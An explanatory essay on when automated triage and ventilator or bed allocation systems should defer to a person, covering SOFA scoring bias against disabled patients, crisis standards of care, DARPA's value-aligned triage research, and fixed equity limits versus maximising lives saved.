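# When automated triage and allocation systems should stop and ask a person

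## How triage systems rank patients, and when saving the most lives conflicts with equal treatment

Triage means ranking patients for treatment when a hospital or rescue service cannot treat all of them at once, or cannot treat some of them at all. Doctors and nurses have long done this by judgement, but today they often use a score, which a computer increasingly calculates.

Suppose a hospital has one ventilator left and two patients with severe pneumonia who need it. Their lungs, kidneys and circulation are in similar condition, and before consciousness is assessed, each has 5 points on the usual organ failure score, where more points mean a higher expected risk of death. One patient has had cerebral palsy all her life and cannot speak intelligibly. The score includes a test of consciousness, the Glasgow Coma Scale, which gives 12 out of 15 to a patient who is wide awake and follows commands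 but makes only unintelligible sounds. That result adds 2 points to her organ failure score, for a total of 7. Under a widely copied set of rationing rules from Pennsylvania, a patient with 5 points is in the top priority group and a patient with 7 is in the group below, so the ventilator goes to the other patient.

The coma scale can overstate the risk of death for people with existing speech or movement disabilities. For example, a patient's speech disability can worsen her score without affecting her chance of surviving pneumonia. The US Department of Health and Human Services warned of this error in its *Interim Guidance on Critical Care Resources Allocation* (2021), written for hospitals of the Indian Health Service, which provides care to Native Americans, and called for adjustments to the score.

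The score was wrong about her, so correcting it ranks the two patients equally without reducing the number of people who survive. Cases are harder when the prediction is right and a rule that protects a disabled or older patient means that fewer people survive. An automated system could decide such a case itself, follow a fixed rule, or stop and ask a person.

### How much of the ranking a computer does

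In an emergency department, a nurse assigns each arriving patient a level of urgency. The common scales are the Emergency Severity Index, the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale and the Manchester Triage Scale, all of which predict hospital admission and death well, according to *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage* (2026). In *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026) studied a software tool that three US emergency departments introduced between 2021 and 2023. The tool uses a patient's age, sex, vital signs, complaint and medical problems to estimate the risk of death or intensive care, of emergency surgery and of admission. Within seconds, it shows the nurse a recommended level from 1 to 5, with reasons, and the nurse may choose a different one.

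Even when the tool only gives advice, it can influence decisions. After it was introduced, the share of visits at the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9 to 35.4 percent, though a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the software caused the whole increase. Some of the study's authors work for Danaher, a diagnostics company. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* describes a similar arrangement with four levels that nine emergency departments in Shanghai have piloted.

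Intensive care is different because some patients may get no bed or ventilator at all. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* describes manual ranking in Boston in April 2020, when redeployed nurses read laboratory values from the electronic records and graded each patient's chronic illnesses. A program can now do much of this. *Automated Calculation of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score* (2026) describes one that takes the worst value in each 24 hours from the intensive care records and excludes coma-scale readings from sedated patients. Patients with a lifelong speech disability would need a similar exception, but someone has to think to add it. People still make the allocation decision. HHS assigned it to a team of three to five people who are not treating the patient, with a full team available at all hours.

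For each donor organ in the United States, a matching program produces an ordered list of candidates, and staff offer the organ down that list until a transplant team accepts. Offering it in a different order is called out-of-sequence allocation. Candidates are not necessarily ranked by expected benefit. J. Bradley Segal wrote in the undated essay *Can algorithms make the rationing of care more equitable and just?* that livers at the time went first to the patients most likely to die within three months, while waiting time had priority for kidneys.

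Responders at a bombing or train crash may have no computer, so they carry out a short algorithm by hand, working from memory or a card. They ask everyone who can walk to move to one side, give those people the lowest priority, then check the rest for breathing, circulation and alertness.

A person normally makes the final decision in all of these settings. The organ list is nearly an exception, because once a team accepts an organ, everyone further down the list loses it, even if no one has looked at their cases.

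### The likeliest survivor and the patient who gains most

"Saving the most lives" has a precise meaning. A patient's gain from a ventilator is the probability that she survives with it minus the probability that she survives without it. Expected lives saved is the sum of those gains over everyone who receives one. Take two invented patients:

| Patient | Survival with the ventilator | Survival without it | Gain |
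|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Ben | 60% | 5% | 55 points |

A ranking by chance of survival would give Anna the ventilator because she is more likely to survive with it. The expected number of survivors would then be 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95. If Ben gets the ventilator, it is 0.70 + 0.60 = 1.30. The *Israeli Position Paper* on triage in the COVID-19 pandemic, from a joint commission that included the country's National Bioethics Council, bases its idea of benefit on this comparison between outcomes with intensive care and on an ordinary ward.

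Most rationing scores estimate only how likely a patient is to die. That is a fair stand-in for the benefit of treatment when everyone in the queue would die without it, because the benefit then equals the chance of surviving with treatment. *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) assumed that patients would die without a ventilator when it modelled rationing in New York, and also tested versions in which 10 or 30 percent of the real-life survivors who lost out in the simulation lived anyway. The assumption is reasonable for ventilators but shakier for intensive care beds, because ward care saves some people, and ranking the healthiest first can give beds to patients like Anna who had a good chance of surviving without them.

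Triage systems must also count either lives or life-years. Counting lives gives every survivor the same weight, while counting life-years weights each life saved by how long the patient can then expect to live, so one 30-year-old with fifty years ahead outweighs two 75-year-olds with ten each. The argument for counting life-years is that the 30-year-old loses more by dying. In the Center for Public Representation's *Evaluation Framework for Crisis Standard of Care Plans* (2020), US disability organisations objected that this penalises people whose disabilities shorten their lives, even when treatment would succeed. They also objected that long-range forecasts are much less certain than short-range ones, and that many disabled people outlive theirs by decades. HHS set survival to hospital discharge as the limit for forecasts, and Utah dropped long-term life expectancy from its rationing rules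 after a complaint, as HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah After it Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2020) reports.

### The SOFA score and crisis standards of care

The score in the opening case is SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment. It gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points, for a total between 0 and 24. The points are based on routine measurements: blood oxygen for the lungs, blood pressure and the drugs that support it for the circulation, creatinine for the kidneys, bilirubin for the liver, platelets for clotting, and the coma scale for the brain.

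Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025), in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*, stress that the designers of the original Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score built it to describe organ failure, and that its use for forecasting death came later. It forecasts death moderately well. Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, tested the original and a revised version on 3.3 million intensive care admissions in nine countries. If one picks at random a patient who died and a patient who lived, the revised score is higher for the one who died about 79 percent of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 77 percent for the original and 50 percent for chance.

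SOFA was poorly suited to COVID-19. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* found that age alone predicted death better than SOFA did in hospital patients with the disease. Many rationing plans treated a score of 6 or more as a sign of poor prospects, but only 33 percent of the study's patients with those scores died.

The revision also matters for the woman with cerebral palsy. Ranzani and colleagues found that each added point multiplied the odds of dying in intensive care by about 1.38, so two points that reflect her speech rather than illness would overstate her odds of death by a factor of about 1.9. Under the new table, a thumbs-up, a fist or a peace sign counts as evidence of normal brain function. This may prevent the error for a patient who cannot speak but can use her hands, but it would not help someone whose disability also affects movement. Lobo and colleagues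 note that, under the new instructions, clinicians should also separate long-standing organ problems from new decline. That is the right fix in principle, provided the patient's record distinguishes the two.

Crisis standards of care turn scores into allocations. They are official rules for rationing treatment when demand exceeds supply in an emergency, and US versions replace first come, first served with priority for the patients likeliest to survive. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, compared three widely imitated sets of SOFA cut-offs:

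| Origin | Top priority | Middle groups | Lowest priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 0–5 | 6–8, then 9–11 | 12 or more |
| New York | 0–7 | 8–11 | 12 or more |
| Maryland | 0–8 | 9–11, then 12–14 | 15 or more |

With 7 points, the woman in the opening case would be one group below the top priority group in Pennsylvania. With the same score and medical condition, she would be in the top group in New York or Maryland, along with the other patient.

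Many plans then adjust the ranking for chronic illness, age, pregnancy or occupation. They also have clinicians decide later whether a patient who was given a ventilator should keep it. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* describes New York's guideline, under which clinicians apply a list of excluding conditions, calculate a SOFA score on admission, and reassess at 48 and 120 hours. A patient who is not improving can lose the ventilator to someone else.

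### Three kinds of conflict

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as disability, race or age. Tennessee's crisis rules once denied hospital admission to people with advanced, untreatable neuromuscular disease who needed help with daily living or a long-term ventilator. The state removed the exclusion in 2020 after a complaint, according to the Center for Public Representation. A defender of the rule could argue that many such patients do have worse odds. The disability organisations accepted that poor short-term odds may count against a patient, but objected to inferring those odds from a diagnosis without assessing the person. HHS (2022) reminded hospitals that US civil rights law stays in force during a crisis.

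Assessing patients individually removes some of these conflicts, especially those based on mistakes, but others remain. Suppose a patient needs a ventilator for ten days because of her disability, and it would raise her chance of survival by 60 percentage points. Two other patients, one arriving today and one in five days, would each need it for five days and gain 50 points. Giving it to her saves an expected 0.6 lives, while giving it to the other two in turn saves 1.0. HHS nevertheless forbade hospitals to count the extra resources that a disability requires, a rule that can reduce the number of lives saved even when every prediction is correct. Hospital policies differed on this issue. *No protocol and no liability* cites a survey of US ventilator policies in which 38.5 percent gave lower priority to patients who would use more resources, and only 26.9 percent specified that disability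 should not decide allocation.

A rule that never mentions a protected group can still discriminate indirectly if it puts that group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. The SOFA score is the one most often suspected of this. Miller and colleagues examined the records of 95,549 patients in 118 US hospitals and found that Black patients died less often than White patients with equal scores. In Pennsylvania's top priority group, 2.7 percent of Black patients' stays ended in death, compared with 3.8 percent of White patients' stays. Creatinine may explain part of the difference. It is higher on average in Black patients than in White patients with the same kidney function, so the score can count healthy kidneys as failing. The Black patients were also almost eight years younger on average, but a small difference in deaths remained after the researchers adjusted for age, chronic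 illness and diagnosis.

Such a finding is hard to act on. To measure the harm, Miller and colleagues raised the cut-offs for Black patients until death rates matched, but a hospital that did this would be ranking patients by race. Age poses the problem more sharply. Ellen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, applied the revised score to 64,015 admissions at one Boston hospital. The score separated survivors from non-survivors about equally well in every documented racial group, but not in every age group. Among patients with a score of 10, 19.3 percent of those aged 18 to 44 died, compared with 24.5 percent of those aged 75 or over. Ignoring age therefore understates older patients' risk relative to younger patients' and means that some lives are lost. Adjusting for age would save those lives by moving older people down the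 list because of their age. Accurate prediction here conflicts with a ban on direct discrimination, and better data will not resolve the conflict.

A dignity constraint forbids treating a person as a mere quantity to be traded, or ranking the worth of lives. It can apply even when no protected group is involved. For example, moving a nurse up the list because she can treat others once she recovers may well save more lives in total, but it ranks the patient she displaces lower for being less useful. HHS ruled out judgements of a person's relative "worth", along with assessments of quality of life. Similarly, if a patient arrives with the ventilator she uses at home, taking it for someone with a better chance might raise expected lives saved. HHS prohibited this in a rule about disability, but the objection also applies to patients without disabilities, because the hospital would be using the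 patient as a source of equipment.

Some philosophers would say that ranking patients by their chance of survival doesn't treat anyone as a quantity, because it gives every life the same weight. So what a dignity constraint requires is much more disputed than what a ban on excluding people by diagnosis requires. That dispute matters for anyone who hopes to write a dignity constraint into software.

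### Equity against efficiency

Since 2020, most triage guidance has aimed to save as many lives as possible while doing justice to vulnerable groups. *The role of social justice in triage revisited* describes this as the predominant position and finds the same two aims in the Council of Europe's 2023 recommendations on medical shortages, which call for non-discrimination and attention to systematically disadvantaged people but also give priority to minimising death and illness. A triage officer with one ventilator still wouldn't know from this guidance which aim should give way when the two conflict.

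Before anyone falls ill, a rule that saves the most lives gives the average person the best chance of surviving, so people who did not know their future health would have reason to choose it. But many people do know something about their future health. A man with severe lung disease can read the rules today and see that he will rank low. If poverty or bad housing contributed to his disease, the ranking disadvantages him further.

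Critics of scoring have proposed a lottery, which gives every eligible patient the same chance, but some ventilators then go to people who die on them while others who would have lived go without. First come, first served is familiar from ordinary practice, but Walsh and colleagues point out that it favours patients with transport, good information and trust in hospitals. Giving equal weight to each life saved and giving each patient an equal chance can both be called equal treatment, but a hospital short of ventilators cannot always do both. Walsh and colleagues simulated eight allocation rules on the records of 2,365 ventilated patients to compare how many lives each would save.

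### Deferral, override and the four answers

A person can become involved in an automated decision in two ways. In an override, someone replaces a decision the system has made or recommended, as when an emergency nurse assigns level 2 after the software suggested level 3. This depends on a person noticing that something is wrong, perhaps late in a busy night shift. In a deferral, the system must itself detect the problem, withhold its decision and pass the case to a person.

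A deferral therefore needs a trigger, the test that makes the system stop. In the opening case, the trigger might be a speech disability noted in the record together with points from the coma scale. The deferral also needs a default, which determines what happens to the patient and the ventilator while the case waits, or if nobody answers. A default that leaves the ventilator with whoever ranked first partly decides the case before a person reviews it.

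There are four main proposals for handling conflicts between saving the most lives and equal treatment or dignity. One is to settle the values in advance, by law or public deliberation, and have the system apply them to every case. Another is to set limits the system may not cross, such as a ban on ranking by disability, and let it save as many lives as it can within them. A third, deferral, is to have the system rank ordinary cases and refer those where the aims conflict to a person. The fourth is to leave all these decisions to people and use software only to inform them.

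People who share the same values can still disagree about which answer to choose, because the choice depends partly on facts. A limit might lead to many additional deaths or hardly any. Deferring to a person helps only if the system can recognise the conflict, and it cannot tell from a total score of 7 alone that two of the points came from a speech disability. Waiting for an answer may harm a patient in respiratory failure and everyone behind her in the queue. A tired person with little time may also decide the case no better than the system would have.

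## The case for settling the values in advance and letting the system decide

A hospital that writes ventilator rules in June is choosing a method, which someone then uses to choose a patient during a surge in January. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) calls the choice of patient a first-order decision and the choice of method a second-order one. The paper draws on work by Cass Sunstein and Edna Ullmann-Margalit and lists rules, presumptions and delegation among the available methods, which narrow what the decision-maker has to consider. Supporters of advance commitment want people to do the moral reasoning in June so that a system can apply the result to every case in January without stopping.

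### Why decide before the patients arrive

The argument starts from the claim that every avoidable death counts equally. Suppose a rule would save nine more people out of 800 than the alternative. A triage officer who sets it aside for a patient she has met may be acting from compassion, but someone she hasn't met, perhaps not yet at the hospital, may die instead. A committee that writes the rule before anyone is ill knows neither patient, so it has no reason to favour either.

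The committee also has time to publish a draft, hear from disability organisations and change its mind. None of this is possible when someone must decide in the middle of the night who gets the last ventilator. Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2021) argue in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* that triage rules must be open to public debate because people disagree about what a rule may take into account. Their example is age, which can help predict survival but which some ethicists think should play no part.

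Stopping to ask a person reopens a question that the public debate had settled. Patients with persistent doctors or well-connected relatives are likely to benefit more from this than patients who arrive alone. Asking also takes time, during which a patient in respiratory failure gets worse and a ventilator may stand idle.

Values settled in advance can include more than the number of lives saved. For example, a legislature could decide how many expected lives it would give up to avoid ranking patients by age, and the system would then apply that trade-off to everyone.

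### How researchers fit a ventilator rule to patient records

Grand-Clément and colleagues worked out what such a rule might look like. They used the records of 807 COVID-19 patients whom a hospital system in the Bronx put on ventilators between March and May 2020. The hospitals kept finding more ventilators and never ran out, so the records show how each patient fared with one. The researchers could therefore simulate a shortage and compare how many patients would have died under different rules.

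They modelled each patient's illness as a Markov decision process, in which a patient moves between states with probabilities that depend only on her current state and on what the staff do. In the simplest version, a state is the patient's SOFA score and whether it is rising or falling. Staff decide on arrival, after 48 hours and after 120 hours whether to give the patient a ventilator (or let her keep it) or exclude her.

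The algorithm represents value judgements as costs. A patient who leaves hospital alive costs 1 and a patient who dies costs 100. Each further stage on the ventilator multiplies the cost by 1.1, because someone else could have used the machine. Exclusion multiplies the cost of a survivor by 1.5 and divides the cost of a death by 1.5, so a death at the first stage costs 100 on the ventilator and about 67 off it. This discourages the algorithm from giving scarce ventilators to people who will die anyway, though it appears to breach the principle that deaths count equally. The researchers tried many other values, and performance in the simulation stayed stable as long as death remained much more costly than survival.

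The algorithm then works backwards. For each state at the last decision point, it compares the expected cost of keeping the patient on the ventilator with that of removing her, and picks the lower. It uses those results as the future costs for the decision at 48 hours, and then does the same for arrival:

vₜ(s) = minₐ [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · vₜ₊₁(s′) ]

Here vₜ(s) is the lowest expected cost from stage t onwards for a patient in state s, c is the immediate cost of action a, and P is the probability that the patient moves to state s′.

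The result is a table with an entry for every state, and the entries may not follow a pattern anyone could explain. The table might remove a patient with 8 points and keep one with 9. It would be hard for staff to remember and for the public to challenge. Grand-Clément and colleagues therefore required the rule at each stage to be a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions. They fitted a new tree at each step as they worked backwards. Simplifying the finished table is unreliable, because its early decisions assume later decisions that the simplified rule no longer makes. The tree that uses only SOFA would fit on a card. It excludes patients who have 11 or more points on arrival or 10 or more at the later checks.

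The hospitals had used up to 253 ventilators at once for these patients. With only 180, and assuming that almost everyone who lost out would die, the simulation gave these results:

| Rule | Average deaths | Deaths due to the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Enough ventilators for everyone | 543 | 0 |
| First come, first served | 585.3 | 42.3 |
| New York's 2015 guidelines | 582.9 | 39.9 |
| Simple tree | 574.1 | 31.1 |
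| Unrestricted optimum | 568.5 | 25.5 |

The simple tree avoids about nine of the deaths that New York's guidelines would have allowed. But it allows five or six more deaths than the rule that nobody can easily read, which is a problem for people who believe every avoidable death counts equally. Their best answer is that staff may not follow a rule they don't understand, and that the public can't object to a criterion it can't see. That is a good reason to accept some additional deaths, but it doesn't establish how many.

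New York's result is a bigger problem for the claim that rules made in calm are better. More than 40 percent of the patients its guidelines excluded on arrival would have survived on a ventilator, compared with 32.7 percent of all patients, so choosing at random whom to turn away at that stage would have been better. The state had written the guidelines for hurricanes and influenza, years before COVID-19. Supporters can reply that the values were sound and only the predictions were wrong, so the aim of saving the most lives can stay fixed while the cut-offs change with the disease. But setting new cut-offs requires records of patients with the new disease, and there are hardly any in the first weeks of a pandemic.

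The researchers also tried adding age to the tree, and deaths went up, probably because dividing 807 patients among more states left too few in each to estimate the probabilities well. The survivors in these records were significantly younger than the patients who died, so the result doesn't show that ignoring age causes no extra deaths.

### What good predictions leave undecided

Letting a system decide also requires accurate predictions. Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies of AI and other digital triage tools. They pooled the four that tested how well a model predicts which adult emergency patients will need critical care or deteriorate. The average AUC, the random-pair measure Ranzani and colleagues used for SOFA, was 0.874, where 0.5 is chance.

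That is a good score, but the four studies behind it date from 2018 to 2021, so it does not describe current models. It also doesn't compare the models with conventional triage. Each study found a higher AUC for its model than for conventional triage, by 0.065 to 0.120, but Ashour and colleagues lacked the data to pool those differences. They expect the AUC in a new setting to fall between 0.80 and 0.92, and they judged only one of the review's 14 prediction-model studies to be at low risk of bias.

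The figure also doesn't show that any lives were saved. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a separate review of 14 studies, found no prospective or randomised trials and no evidence of a direct benefit such as lower mortality.

Even if a model had a perfect trial record, someone would still have to decide how much risk justifies urgent care, because an AUC measures how well the model ranks patients by risk. In a projection by Ashour and colleagues, AI triage led to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits and 45 to 120 more false alarms. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a missed illness is compared with a false alarm.

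If missing an emergency is r times as bad as making an unnecessary referral, it makes sense to refer anyone whose probability of having an emergency exceeds 1/(1 + r). That threshold is 50 percent when r is 1 and about 9 percent when r is 10. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) used this relationship to estimate the r implicit in a language model's recommendations. They asked each model for the probability of an emergency in a written case, asked separately for a recommendation, and found the value of r that best explained the two sets of answers.

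Yamin and colleagues were following up an earlier finding that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, had recognised only 48 percent of clear emergencies in a set of written cases. The model reportedly behind the service ranked the same cases well by urgency. When the researchers told it to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, it sent roughly 50 percent more of the true emergencies to hospital, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. They could not reproduce the service exactly, and the model's implicit ratio between the two kinds of error did not explain all of the service's mistakes. The implicit ratios varied widely across the GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models they tested, and clinicians could not easily have predicted them.

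A hospital that installs a triage model without stating its priorities still gets priorities that nobody chose. This is some of the best evidence for settling values in advance.

### DARPA's attempt to build in a medic's values

The fullest attempt to build human judgement into a triage system beforehand is In the Moment, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) explains that experienced people disagree about hard triage decisions, so there is no agreed right answer on which to train a system. Matt Turek, the programme manager, rejected "one-size-fits-all risk values" because combat situations and commanders' intentions change. The programme instead measures how a trusted person tends to decide and has the system decide in the same way. Turek expected the work to support both fully automated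 decisions and decisions that people can override, according to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023).

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, describe four attributes on which medics differ:

- **Merit focus:** how far someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened.
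- **Affiliation focus:** how far someone favours patients with closer ties to their own military unit.
- **Personal safety:** how much weight someone gives to their own safety when triage is dangerous.
- **Search or stay:** whether someone tends to look for more casualties or to keep treating the current ones.

A medic's answers to test scenarios give a score on each attribute, and those scores become the system's target. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, describe how a system can use a language model to match that target. For each attribute, the model receives a definition and five similar worked examples, writes a reason, and then scores every option. A simple formula picks the option whose scores lie closest to the target. They tested the method on everyday moral questions and on chatbot answers. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes the company's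 use of it for battlefield triage in DARPA's programme.

In an invented case, the target medic scores 0.9 on merit and 0.1 on affiliation, so she cares a lot about blame and very little about which unit a patient belongs to. One casualty is an attacker from another unit, and the other is his victim, who serves in the medic's unit.

| Option | Merit | Affiliation | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
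| Treat the attacker first | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Treat the victim first | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The system treats the victim first, and the severity of the injuries affects this calculation only if one of the attributes covers it. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) describes a demonstration in which a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief is in worse condition. A language model treated the thief first when it had no target, but treated the other person first when it had a target of high "moral desert", an earlier name for something close to merit focus.

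*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) introduced the programme's first triage dataset, which has 62 scenarios covering six attributes: protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert and utilitarianism. Only six scenarios test fairness. *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported frequent labelling errors, revised the scenarios and expanded the set to 200. Even with the DecisionFlow method, GPT-4o, now an old model, made the choice that matched the target in 90.5 percent of cases when the target was high on an attribute, but in only 68 percent when it was low. A language model's own leanings can evidently still affect its choices when someone has given it a profile to follow.

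McVay and colleagues then tested whether military medical staff trust a system that resembles them. The 64 participants whose results they analysed came from the Virginia Air National Guard and an Army infantry division in Hawaii, and most were combat medics. The researchers measured each participant's attributes, then showed them decisions by a system close to their own profile, a system far from it, and a baseline not matched to any profile. Participants trusted a system more the closer its decisions were to their own, with a correlation of about 0.22. When they had to delegate to either the system close to their profile or the baseline, they chose the close one 85 percent of the time.

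The two figures are compatible. A correlation of 0.22 means similarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in trust, but a small advantage can still decide most choices between two options. The 85 percent figure comes from a choice between two machines, so it does not show that a medic would rather delegate than decide for herself.

### Trust and equal treatment

A medic's trust in a system doesn't show that the system is right. A medic who puts victims ahead of worse-injured attackers will tend to trust a system that does the same, and a medic who ignores blame will tend to trust one that ignores it. The two medics can give high ratings to systems that would treat the same two casualties in opposite orders. Neither rating measures how many casualties would survive, and a medic could even trust a system because it reproduces the medic's own prejudice.

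DARPA's programme also departs from the argument for advance commitment, which relied on public debate and one rule for everybody to justify settling the values early. The programme settles them before the emergency, but it takes them from an individual, without public scrutiny. A casualty's place in the queue could therefore depend on whose profile the system is using.

Affiliation focus, the tendency to favour members of one's own group, shows why scrutiny matters. Hu and colleagues, working on the same programme, defined fairness as treating people alike whatever their group, and gave this tendency as an example of unfairness. The later trial treated it as a preference for the system to match. An army might argue that a medic owes something special to the soldiers she serves with. But a hospital that gave its staff's relatives priority over equally ill strangers would struggle to call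 that equal treatment, even if its software accurately reproduced the doctors' wishes.

British military scientists have tested the idea with more disputed criteria. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes trials in October 2025 in which the factors included merit, affiliation, length of life and quality of life. Quality of life is one of the criteria that HHS told hospitals not to use. The medics learned only afterwards that the "medic" to whom they might delegate was an AI.

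*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) acknowledges that anyone who builds a system that can follow different people's values has to decide which values it may follow, and may want to forbid some. The builder cannot make that decision by measuring how much people trust the system, because people who hold a forbidden preference would trust the system more for following it.

### Values that others can read and change

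Supporters of advance commitment can reasonably reply that some medics already favour their own unit, and that usually nobody can tell how much. Once the preference is a number in a file, a lawyer or a patients' group can find it and demand that the army set it to zero. In Adams and colleagues' method, the language model scores the options once, and the formula can then apply any target to those scores. An auditor could therefore rerun a thousand past cases without the affiliation preference and count how many casualties would have had a different priority, which nobody can do with a medic's memory of past decisions.

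The auditor also has to compare the system's decisions with the values stated in the file, because the system may not follow them. Yamin and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 closely followed the cost ratio they gave it, while two Claude models shifted their decisions in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios. Some smaller models hardly shifted theirs when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. The auditor can make this comparison with the same method that revealed the implicit values.

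People inspecting the system can also find only what someone thought to write down. If a speech disability adds two points to a patient's SOFA score, and the disability isn't among the four attributes in the patient's profile, the system would apply its approved values to a mistaken prediction.

People also have to inspect the rules. New York's guidelines were public from 2015, so Grand-Clément and colleagues could test them on real patients' records. They found that the guidelines barely improved on first come, first served. But the records came from the first wave of the pandemic, so the test came after hospitals might have had to use the guidelines.

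## The case for fixed limits the system may not cross

If a triage system stores an army's preference for its own soldiers as a number, a lawyer can demand that the army set it to zero, but a later commander can raise it again. People who favour fixed limits think that some of these numbers should not be adjustable. They would let a system save as many lives as it can but forbid it, for example, to rank patients by disability, however many more lives that would save.

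Supporters of fixed limits argue on moral grounds that some claims do not weaken when more people have competing ones. Their practical argument is that a protection matters most when it is hard to keep, because that is when people are tempted to abandon it. If a system may ignore a ban on ranking patients by disability whenever following it would lead to a death, the ban fails in exactly the cases for which disabled patients wanted it.

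### Price, dignity and whether numbers count

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant distinguished between things that have a price and things that have dignity. An equivalent can replace anything that has a price, as one ventilator can replace another. People have dignity, so they have no equivalent. A hospital that lets one patient die and thinks that saving two others more than makes up for losing her seems to treat her as if she had a price.

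The main reply is that when there are too few ventilators, the hospital will let someone die whatever it does. If it saves the two, it isn't using the third patient, because its plan would have worked just as well if she had never arrived. Kant's distinction therefore supports a ban on taking the ventilator a patient brought from home more clearly than it supports a ban on giving an unused ventilator to someone with better odds.

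John Taurek went further in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He imagined six people who will die without a drug. One needs the whole supply, and the other five need a fifth of it each. Most people would save the five, but Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone a 50 percent chance. He argued that nobody suffers the loss of five lives, because each of the five would lose only his own, just as the sixth person would.

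Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon developed the best-known reply. Suppose a rescuer can save either the person on one side or the person on the other, so a coin toss is fair. Then a second person joins one side. If the rescuer still tosses a coin, the newcomer has made no difference to the decision and can complain that the rescuer ignored her. Counting people can therefore be a way to respect each of them.

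This is a good answer to Taurek, but it covers only part of triage. Hospitals often have to choose between patients with different odds when the same number will get beds either way. It is less obvious that a patient who would benefit slightly more from a bed should always come first.

### How a limit changes the calculation

Suppose a hospital has 100 intensive care beds and 200 patients who need one. A bed raises the chance of survival by 60 percentage points for the 100 patients in group A, and by 50 points for the 100 in group B, who all have a long-term lung condition. If *a* beds go to group A and the rest to group B, the expected number of lives saved is

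0.6*a* + 0.5(100 − *a*) = 50 + 0.1*a*

Moving a bed from group B to group A saves an average of 0.1 more lives, so a system that only maximises lives saved gives all 100 beds to group A and saves 60 people.

If a limit lets the share of group A that gets a bed exceed the share of group B by at most *g* percentage points, the system can give group A no more than 50 + *g*/2 beds and can save at most 55 + 0.05*g* patients.

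| Permitted gap | Beds for A | Beds for B | Lives saved | Cost of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points (no limit) | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 60 points | 80 | 20 | 58 | 2 |
| 20 points | 60 | 40 | 56 | 4 |
| 0 points (equal rates) | 50 | 50 | 55 | 5 |

This method is called constrained optimisation, and 0.05 is the limit's shadow price, the number of lives lost for each percentage point by which the limit tightens. It is constant here because everyone within a group is alike. In a real hospital it usually starts low and rises as the limit tightens, because the first beds to be reassigned move between patients with nearly equal odds. Either way, a committee can calculate how many lives a limit would lose before adopting it.

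The example also shows why someone might accept five fewer lives saved in return for equal rates. A bed would help a patient in group B almost as much as one in group A, yet without the limit nobody in group B gets one. Under equal rates, each patient in group A has a 30 percent chance that a bed will save her life, and each patient in group B has a 25 percent chance. Without the limit, these chances become 60 percent and zero. This raises the average chance from 27.5 percent to 30, but people who already know they have a lung condition would lose any chance of being saved by a bed.

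Instead of fixing a limit, a legislature that settles its values in advance could decide how many lives it would give up to close the gap by one point. Say it chooses 0.06. At the benefits above, closing the gap by one point loses 0.05 lives, so the system closes it completely. Then a new disease arrives that is harder on group B, and a bed raises its members' chance of survival by only 40 points. Closing the gap now loses 0.1 lives per point, which is more than the legislature would accept, so the system gives every bed to group A. Group B loses all its protection because its members' odds got worse. The legislature could soften this by accepting more lives lost per point when the gap is wider, but the protection would still shrink as closing the gap required giving up more lives.

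A fixed limit has the opposite weakness, because it applies no matter how many lives are lost as a result. If a bed raised survival in group B by only 5 percentage points, giving both groups beds at equal rates would save 32.5 lives instead of 60. Few people would defend that. The natural remedy is to offer beds only to patients with a reasonable prospect of benefiting, and to apply the limit among them. Someone then has to decide what counts as reasonable, so that part of the rule again depends on numbers.

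### Lotteries as a fixed rule

With 200 patients, Taurek's coin toss becomes a lottery. If the hospital draws 100 names at random, it can expect to save 55 people, the same number as if it gave beds to both groups at equal rates. Every patient has an equal chance, but the rates may differ because group A will usually get between 43 and 57 beds. Drawing 50 names at random from each group would make both the chances and the rates equal.

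Some philosophers prefer a weighted lottery, in which patients with more to gain have better odds. If the odds are proportional to the benefit, group A can expect about 54.5 beds and group B 45.5, and the hospital saves about 55.5 lives. The weighting recovers only half a life of the five lost under a plain lottery, because the two groups' benefits are so close.

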